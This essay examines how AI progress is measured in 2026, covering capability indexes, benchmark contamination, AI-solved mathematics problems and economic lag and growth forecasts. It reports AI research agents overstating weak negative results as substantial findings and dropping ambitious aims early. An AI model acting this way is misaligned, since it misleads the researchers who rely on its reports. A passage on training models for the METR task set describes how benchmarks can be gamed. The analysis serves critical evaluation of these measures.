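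There is some evidence that models' abilities are general. Models have improved at a set of puzzles that Epoch AI took from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have used in training. They also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which they rebuild whole software packages. But companies' priorities also affect what their models do well. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fall short on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

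The single scale also fits human results poorly. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds these results to the data and points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI, so no single ranking of difficulty can suit both. It therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. Both of Epoch AI's explanations are probably partly right, and the index is safer for comparing models with each other than for judging how close they are to people.

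### Contamination and training for the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes questions later used to test it, so its score partly reflects memorization. Esposito and Zhang say that researchers have documented this for GPT-4, Llama 2 and other leading systems, and that easy questions are the most likely to leak into training data because they circulate most widely.

The usual defence is to keep the test questions secret. METR keeps some tasks private and will test open models only through hosting companies that retain no data. But outsiders cannot check whether secret questions are fair. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the questions hidden and regularly replacing them, while publishing the procedures for writing and marking them.

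A company can also train for a test without seeing the questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an early version of the chart included only six tasks lasting two to four hours, that most of them came from cybersecurity contests, and that public documents described their topics. A developer could have lengthened its model's horizon considerably by training on such contests.

An index of many benchmarks is harder to manipulate than a single benchmark, because improving one score moves the total only a little. A company could train for all of them, but it would then have to make its model better at mathematics, programming and much else, which is close to what the index is supposed to measure. This defence fails if the gains vanish on unfamiliar tasks, so tests like the undisclosed game, which check for this, are more valuable than their subject suggests.

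### Tasks that a program can mark

Most benchmarks use tasks whose answers a program can check, because this makes testing cheap and consistent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this favors well-defined work, and that time horizons extrapolated from the ECI are many times longer than those OpenAI and Google find in their own research. METR concedes much of this. Its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, its agents did worse on messier ones, and they perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program grades it.

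How companies train models also contributes to the bias. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded in those fields. The skills that are easiest to test automatically are therefore also the easiest to improve, so automatically marked benchmarks will tend to show faster progress than AI is making overall.

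Testers can respond by using human judges, as Hong did with Epoch AI's own work. METR's November update included tasks of this sort. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks still measure capabilities, and testers used them to find a weakness without waiting for economic data. But human marking is slower and more open to dispute, so it loses some of the advantages of testing.

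### What a point is worth

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming at any temperature. He accepts that a higher score is usually evidence of a better model, but argues that scores may show only the order of models, not how much better one is than another. On a benchmark that required scientific breakthroughs, for example, going from 0% to 5% would matter far more than going from 50% to 55%.

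Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that it chose the range of the ECI for convenience, and compares the index to Elo ratings in chess, which also have no maximum. The comparison makes ECI points seem a little more uniform than they are. A given gap in Elo points always implies the same odds of winning a game, but an ECI point has an exact meaning only on a particular benchmark. By Epoch AI's formula, five ECI points multiply the odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and by 2.9 on ARC-AGI.

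A gain on the scale is easier to grasp when compared with a familiar one, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also tried converting gains into time horizons, but equal increases in human working time don't mean equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

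This objection matters little for rankings, because stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the order of the models unchanged, but it matters more for claims about speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report which found that Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast on the ECI since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a point near 170 represents a smaller improvement than a point near 140, some of that acceleration comes from the scale. Comparing companies would help to settle this. If other developers' progress also speeds up when their models reach the same scores, the scale is the more likely cause, but if only Anthropic's does, something probably changed at Anthropic.

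## The case for scientific milestones

An AI system cannot have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, so milestones avoid the contamination that weakens benchmarks. In mathematics, a computer can also check the result, which leaves much less room for dispute than a marker's opinion of a report. The boldest claim is that a system with good new ideas could speed up technological progress, because technology grows out of such ideas.

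In August 2026, Epoch AI wrote that AI could plausibly produce enough valuable new ideas to have an unprecedented impact, but that mathematicians still seemed to describe its insights as the sort people regularly have. By the end of November, AI had solved hundreds more problems, some of them famous.

### What AI solved in 2026

A smooth formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that the true count always stays close to this estimate. For example, the formula gives about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis guarantees that the error at that point is less than 550. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) states the hypothesis formally as the claim that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line.

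Alpöge worked towards the proof with Claude for months. He took ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then did much of the rest, including parts in areas of mathematics he doesn't know well. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. It has 17 million lines and is written for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before.

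The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2008, is about how much of its input a quantum computer has to read. To answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random 0s and 1s, an ordinary computer looks at one bit at a time, while a quantum computer can spread each look over many bits. The conjecture implies that, for most such strings, a quantum computer still can't answer the question with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one.

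The reasoning appears in PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the start-up Physical Superintelligence. If the quantum computer takes *T* looks, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with values between 0 and 1 and a degree *d* of at most 2*T*. A bit's influence is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. The conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of the polynomial's value, however many bits there are. In PSI's example,

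f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while no other bit's influence exceeds 0.02. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, and continue until the polynomial hardly varies. By then it knows roughly how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes, and the number of looks it has taken grows only like a fixed power of *T*.

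PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, produced a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, and the proof assistant Lean verified it. According to Aaronson (2026) in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, four specialists who had proved a special case in August have since written an exposition of the proof.

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cabling needed to join every house in a village. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding one without random choices, in time that grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their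 own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

The cryptographic results concern lattices, which are regular grids of points. In a grid with hundreds of dimensions, finding two points that are very close is extremely hard, and new encryption standards rely on this difficulty to resist quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model found, with proofs checked in Lean. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth gives a quantum attack on certain lattices with extra structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its initial assessment that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but it expects the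 attack to improve.

The Riemann hypothesis was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Another is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for fluid flow, can break down. In September, OpenAI's internal model proved that in rare cases they predict an infinite speed, Scientific American reported. The Taiwanese outlet Yam News listed what was still open in late November: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the mass-gap half of the Yang–Mills problem. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

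### What a checked proof settles

The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the Riemann proof a day after its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages also accepted the proof, so it is very unlikely to depend on a bug in Lean.

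Long proofs written by people are rarely checked so quickly and conclusively. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people using AI models had found problems in it.

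A Lean check gives certainty only about what is in the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof OpenAI released for its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be true and proved, but the check gives no assurance about the written argument. Many results have no Lean proof. OpenAI released more than 370 results on 6 October, and Aaronson (2026) noted the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that only some came with Lean proofs and that people had understood almost none of the results.

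A valid proof also doesn't show how much of the thinking the AI did. Alpöge is an expert who guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to Quanta Magazine. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem, which OpenAI denies. Someone judging AI by milestones therefore needs to know how each proof came about, as well as whether it is valid.

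Some of the ideas look new. One of the October results was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told her husband, Aaronson, that OpenAI's proof uses "a completely new bizarre code". This does not fit well with the August view that AI has only the kinds of ideas people regularly have. But she also said the paper was impossible to read without AI help, and she still suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

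### Counting milestones

A single milestone gives no rate of progress, and several are hard to add up. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP differ, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P and NP differ. A day later OpenAI finished working out how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers must grow with *n*. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had proved in October that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and had now proved that nothing lower is. These four proofs could count as four milestones or as two. Either way, an unweighted count treats each milestone as equal to the Riemann hypothesis.

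The bigger difficulty is that companies seldom publish their failures. A model that solves 370 of 500 problems is far more dependable than one that solves 370 of 50,000, but the two press releases would be identical. Aaronson was surprised not to find his own conjecture among OpenAI's October results. "Surely they tried it", he wrote, and wondered whether it was really so much harder than the problems OpenAI's model had solved.

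One exception is Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), which describes a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, though Claude did improve a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that are on the critical line. Because Anthropic published this in August, the November proof is some evidence about speed as well as ability. It is hard to say how strong that evidence is, since Alpöge's guidance may account for part of the difference.

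Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems brings milestones closer to a repeatable measure. It collects unsolved problems that Epoch AI chose because each has a reasonable chance of requiring what people would recognise as a new idea. Testers can try every new model on the same problems, so failures count too. Epoch AI treats a solution as a reason to look for a surprising idea, not as proof of one. The main drawback is that after somebody publishes a solution, later models may have learned it, and the problem becomes an ordinary benchmark question.

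TheoPhysEval (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger sample of less famous problems. It consists of 50 well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Experts had answers but hadn't published them. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had first marked several of these wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions. Since the answers were already known, this is a benchmark and not a set of milestones, but it is good evidence that AI's success extends to routine research calculations. It can't show much about the next model, because GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem.

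### Problems that people have already posed

These successes are concentrated in fields where the question is stated exactly and a computer or an expert can check the answer. Researchers often have neither advantage. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on this less clearly defined work, using what it calls shadow evaluations. The test took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for computing power, and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

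The experts rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first proposals closely resembled what the human researchers had tried. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of the model budget unspent. As instructed, they also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and identified many of the faults the experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

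Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who knew that AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach to the question. When the team repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. Both models are older than the ones behind the November proofs. But Hong's trial that month, which included the newest public models, also found that the models relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

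People do part of the research for a scientific milestone before the AI starts, by choosing the question and agreeing on what would settle it. The shadow evaluations left much more of this to the agents, which had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon a line of work. Forecasts in which AI automates AI research also depend on those skills, so milestones in mathematics are weaker evidence for such forecasts than their difficulty suggests.

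### Fame and usefulness

Mathematicians don't rank problems by their practical value. The Navier–Stokes problem comes from physics, but before OpenAI's proof, Tao (2026) wrote that a solution would not radically change how people model the weather or climate. Engineers already know from experience what their simulations can and cannot do. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture rules out a kind of quantum speedup that most experts did not expect, and Aaronson says it changes nothing about how to build quantum computers. For minimum spanning trees, Bernard Chazelle had already published a method in 2000 so close to the ideal that nobody would notice the difference on a real network.

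The lattice attack is much less famous than the Riemann hypothesis but probably more consequential. Within days, the American standards agency, NIST, assessed it and said it still had confidence in its standards. An attack that broke those standards would be an emergency long before it changed any productivity figure. This is a good reason to follow research results closely, but to choose them by their consequences rather than by how long experts had been stuck on the problem.

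Tao also worries that AI could solve a famous problem in a way that spoils it as a source of further advances. Mathematicians value hard problems partly for the methods they develop while trying to solve them. Three AI-assisted results appeared on 20 November, and Tao (2026) listed them in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* by how far people had "digested" them. A human-readable proof about a simpler set of fluid equations came first, and the Riemann proof, which then existed only in Lean, came last. Ranking the results by fame would almost reverse this order.

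### Bottlenecks in science

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that making discoveries easier would transform technology. They wrote in *AI Snake Oil* that producing new findings is not the bottleneck in science. Suppose hospitals can run 100 drug trials a year and one in ten leads to an approved drug. If AI proposes ten times as many candidate drugs, the trials will still lead to only ten approved drugs a year, and the list of untested candidates will grow.

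AI may also improve the later steps. If it chose candidates well enough for two in ten to succeed, trials at the same hospitals would yield 20 drugs. In their article with Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that pointing to clinical trials should start the discussion rather than end it, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could change their procedures. Epoch AI is undecided, but thinks physical testing might well slow everything down.

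Mathematics offers some evidence for the reply. Checking and explaining proofs might have become the bottleneck in mathematics, but computers checked the Riemann proof in about a day. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Explaining it is taking longer. Rubinstein has also used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to the proof, but the 22 November draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

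Medicine is harder to speed up in this way, because a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how good the software is. AI could help by reducing the number of such trials needed, or by finding early signs that reliably predict the later results. Evidence that it was doing so would come from the length and success rate of trials, not from proofs about prime numbers.

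## How long economic effects lag behind capabilities

Drug trials are one example of a general pattern in which a technology improves for years before the economy produces much more with it. The length of the delay affects which measure to trust, because growth figures would reflect fairly recent AI capabilities if the delay were two years, but models long out of use if it were forty.

### Electrification

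The electric motor is the standard historical example of this lag. American factories first used electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883, but Devine (1983) estimates in *From Shafts to Wires* that steam engines still provided around 80% of the capacity to drive machines at the turn of the century. By 1929, electric motors provided 78% of that capacity.

A steam-powered factory usually had one central engine, which turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines. The whole system turned all day even if few machines were in use, and when a main shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor, powered by wire from a dam upriver, drove 1,200 looms this way, and the mill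 worked much as before.

Engineers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor (unit drive). Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, with machines arranged in the order that materials reached them. Managers could also alter one department without shutting down the others. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces much of the American productivity surge of the 1920s to these changes. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

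In a 1990 study of the dynamo, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, the economic historian Paul David explained why the economic benefits of electricity lagged. Installing an electric motor in a factory built for steam gained the owner little. A new building designed for electricity would have gained much more, but it was not worth the expense while the old factory still worked and was already paid for.

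The forty-year delay for electricity is not a direct guide to AI. Some of that time was spent making electricity good enough and cheap enough. Devine reports that in 1891 steam was still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power, and David and Wright find that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper. Labor conditions also contributed to the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade before, which pushed firms to use workers better.

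The order of events is probably a better guide to AI than the number of years. Factory owners first replaced the old machine with the new one, which brought a small gain, and got the large gain only when they redesigned the factory. A law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot but keeps all its old approval steps is at the same stage as the Taftville mill.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms spend money on redesign before it pays off, and this spending is poorly measured in standard statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this explains why productivity growth often slows when a general-purpose technology arrives. Their best-known example is the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

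Suppose a firm has 100 staff who produce 100 units a year. When it adopts AI, ten of them spend a year redesigning procedures and training their colleagues. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the firm has produced a better way of working. If statisticians counted that as an investment, valued at what it cost to produce, the firm's output would still be 100. They count new machines this way, but mostly leave out new procedures and training.

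Two years later the redesign is finished, all 100 staff are back at their usual work, and they produce 115 units. Measured productivity has risen by 28% from its low point. Some of this rise is the return on the earlier investment, but because nobody recorded that investment, the return is counted as TFP growth. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. On a chart, the error dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

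This investment does not appear in the accounts, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors infer it from share prices. If a company buys $10 million of computers and its market value rises by $25 million, they take the extra $15 million as a sign of the training, procedures and other adjustment costs that came with the computers. They estimate that American TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017, mostly because of software. The effect of AI was still small in 2018, but growing.

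This method would be hard to trust for AI in 2026, because it would count any excess enthusiasm among investors as money firms had spent on reorganising. A more basic problem is that the J-curve can be used to excuse almost any bad figure. Productivity would also be flat if AI were simply a disappointment, a possibility the paper acknowledges. Better evidence would be direct records of how many hours firms spend on redesign and retraining, together with a later rise in output at the firms that spent the most hours. Without such records, a weak productivity figure is poor evidence for either side.

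### Human speed or software speed

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known argument for a long lag in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect transformative effects to take decades, with a separate speed limit at each of the four steps from capability to adaptation. They think the effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because a better model does not remove most of the obstacles. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks, although better technology exists.

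That September they added in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effect depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Most American doctors used AI, but much of this use was for routine jobs such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

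Narayanan made a similar comparison in slides for a World Bank conference. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it. On those figures, a model twice as helpful would add less than one more percentage point, while getting people to use it for more of the day could add much more.

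However, firms don't need new buildings to adopt AI. They can get it through software they already use, and an update from the supplier reaches all of them at once. AI can also do some of the work of adoption. For example, it can read the documentation for an old payroll system, write the code that connects the old system to a new one, and draft training notes for staff. If AI does enough of this work, each improvement in its capabilities will also shorten the lag, which better electric motors could not do for factory owners.

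Narayanan and Kapoor concede only that instant deployment probably made diffusion slightly faster, but one of their own examples supports a larger effect. Use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically between a quick answer and a slower one. Use had been low largely because of a badly designed menu rather than stubborn habit, and OpenAI fixed the menu with a software update. This obstacle was easy to remove because nobody had to change a job or a law. For harder obstacles, OpenAI was sending its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, so in 2025 the models evidently could not do all the integration work on their own.

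The evidence from 2026 is mixed too. Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in five months, which suggests that customers were not slow to buy AI. But *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a McKinsey survey of companies that summer found a gap between what individuals gained from AI and what their companies gained. Companies were finally reporting benefits, along with rising costs and slow improvements in revenue. This is roughly what we would expect if companies adopted AI without reorganising their work, like factories that attached electric motors to their old drive shafts. Companies seem to buy AI faster than they reorganise around it, though a single survey cannot show how quickly the gap is closing.

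The most radical objection is that AI will become capable enough to get around these obstacles. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make most estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits come from regulations and institutions, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. But they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

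Narayanan and Kapoor's framework also implies that slow adoption should slow the development of AI, because AI needs to learn from practical use. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. So far, mathematics fits that scenario better. AI went from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis with little need for customers, because computers could check the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about work such as nursing or management, where it often takes months of practice to learn whether a decision was good.

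### Bottlenecks

Even if firms adopted AI instantly, output might grow much less than capability, because tasks depend on each other. Suppose a company produces reports, which must be drafted and checked. The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one task makes up for less of the other. At zero, extra drafts are useless without extra checking. At 0.5, extra drafts help a little. If drafting becomes 10% cheaper relative to checking, the company raises its ratio of drafting to checking by only about 5%.

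With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, output is the harmonic mean of the two tasks:

output = 1 / (0.5/D + 0.5/C)

*D* is the amount of drafting and *C* the amount of checking. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. Suppose AI makes drafting free and unlimited. The drafting term disappears, and output doubles to 1/0.5 = 2. If the ten people who used to draft become checkers, *C* rises to 2 and output rises to 4.

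The gains are far smaller if the free task had a small initial weight. If that weight is *w*, output rises to 1/(1 − *w*) times its old level if the freed workers are idle, and to 1/(1 − *w*)² times its old level if they all move to the remaining tasks.

| Weight of the tasks that become free | Gain if labour stays in place | Gain if freed labour moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 23% |
| 30% | 43% | 104% |
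| 50% | 100% (doubles) | 300% (quadruples) |
| 90% | 900% (10 times) | 9,900% (100 times) |

This explains how test scores can keep rising while output hardly moves. If AI made drafting ten times as productive, instead of free, output would already reach 1.82 even if nobody changed jobs. Another tenfold improvement would raise it only to 1.98. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) includes a real example from the economist Charles Jones. The computer on an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

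The same formula gives limits for whole industries. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* calculates that fully automating software, which is about 2% of the economy, would raise GDP by only about 2%. Automating all cognitive work, roughly 30% of the economy, would raise it by a little over 40%. Both figures assume that displaced workers don't move to other jobs, so they are too low if programmers and accountants find other useful work.

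But small early gains can be a poor guide to later ones, as the bottom row of the table shows. Automating the first tenth of tasks adds 11% to output, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it, even with labour left in place. The blog Windows on Theory considers a case where the share of tasks left to people halves every six months. AI would go from doing half of all tasks to doing 97% in two years, and by the formula, output would rise from twice its original level to 32 times. The blog calls this assumption extremely aggressive, because it ignores diffusion and because automation has historically been slow and steady.

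Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, fitted a model with such "weak links" to the historical record and let AI automate the production of ideas as well as goods. Growth accelerates in their model, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. The result depends on the assumption that the future pace of automation will resemble the past, which the other side disputes.

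### One formula, two forecasts

Economists can disagree by a factor of ten even when they agree on the method. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu published one forecast of AI's effect on TFP, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published another. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that both used the same formula:

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks profitable to automate × average cost saving × labour's share

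A task is exposed if AI could do it or help with it. The last term is there because the savings are on labour, which is only part of the cost of production.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
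| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The figures for exposed tasks and profitable tasks account for most of the difference. If Acemoglu had used the higher figure for exposed tasks and changed nothing else, his forecast would have been 2.0%. Using only the higher figure for profitable tasks would have made it 1.4%, and using only the higher cost saving would have made it 1.0%, while changing labour's share would have had little effect.

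Capability measures are mainly evidence about the first input to Acemoglu's estimate, the share of tasks AI can do. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, which is a good reason to raise that share. The second input, the share of those tasks worth handing over, depends more on what it costs a firm to install, supervise and correct AI, and benchmark scores are weak evidence of those costs. Someone who thinks Acemoglu was too pessimistic about models could still accept his estimate of the second input.

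A 2026 paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues uses a similar calculation for three scenarios to 2030. The modest scenario resembles Acemoglu's, with 20% of tasks affected and AI used for 20% of those, and gives a gain of 0.7% over six years. The extreme scenario raises these inputs to 50% and 60%, uses a much larger cost saving, and gives a gain of 13.4%. All these calculations value savings on the tasks that people do now. The formula leaves out new products, faster research and the cost of reorganising, so its estimates could be too low or too high.

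### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) agree with enthusiasts that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. They still consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies.

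Doubling the size of the American economy in 15 years would be very fast. It would take growth of 4.7% a year, and the economy now grows by about 2%. Moll and Imas recommend asking how rich people will be at some future date before naming a growth rate, because growth rates make huge changes sound small. At 16.6% a year, for example, people would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

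They agree that standard theory allows explosive growth. Normally, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many workers to use them. If machines can replace the workers too, that limit disappears. But Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth would require five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on the things that AI automates.
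3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, so that technology itself advances explosively.

The second assumption raises the bottleneck problem again, this time in what customers buy. If AI makes legal advice and films almost free, people may spend the savings on land or on care from another person, neither of which AI can multiply. Whatever was still slow to improve would then make up a growing share of the economy. The third assumption might fail if automation took away the wages people would have spent on its products.

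A chain of five conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each had an independent 70% chance, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But the conditions are not independent. AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere, so the first and fifth would tend to hold or fail together. The fourth would be less likely to hold if those two did, since more capable AI is also better at breaking into computer systems.

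Growth can also become very fast long before automation is complete. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in its simulation model, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. This is compatible with the bottleneck table, which gives the size of the gain but not how long it takes. If the 43% gain from automating 30% of tasks arrived over two years, that alone would produce growth of about 20% a year. Over twenty years, the same gain would add about 1.8% a year. So the disagreement over explosive growth is largely about how quickly AI diffuses through the economy.

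If Moll and Imas are right, AI could help double incomes in 15 years without annual growth ever reaching the 10% that Nadella's test requires.

### A tipping point in coordination

All these explanations treat the lag as a matter of time. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that AI may instead lack one particular ability, coordination, and that the economy could change suddenly once AI has enough of it. In the paper's model, competence, or skill at particular tasks, raises a firm's output per worker at any size, while coordination determines how large the firm can grow before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the benefits of dividing up the work.

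Their illustrative economy has coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two skills, so each person working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 4 at both skills would easily beat every individual in a test but lose to the team.

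The formula for the most productive size of firm is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

People in the example have a coordination score of 0.75, so the best size for their firm is six members. At 0.95 the best size is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 there is no limit on size, and one firm can supply a large market.

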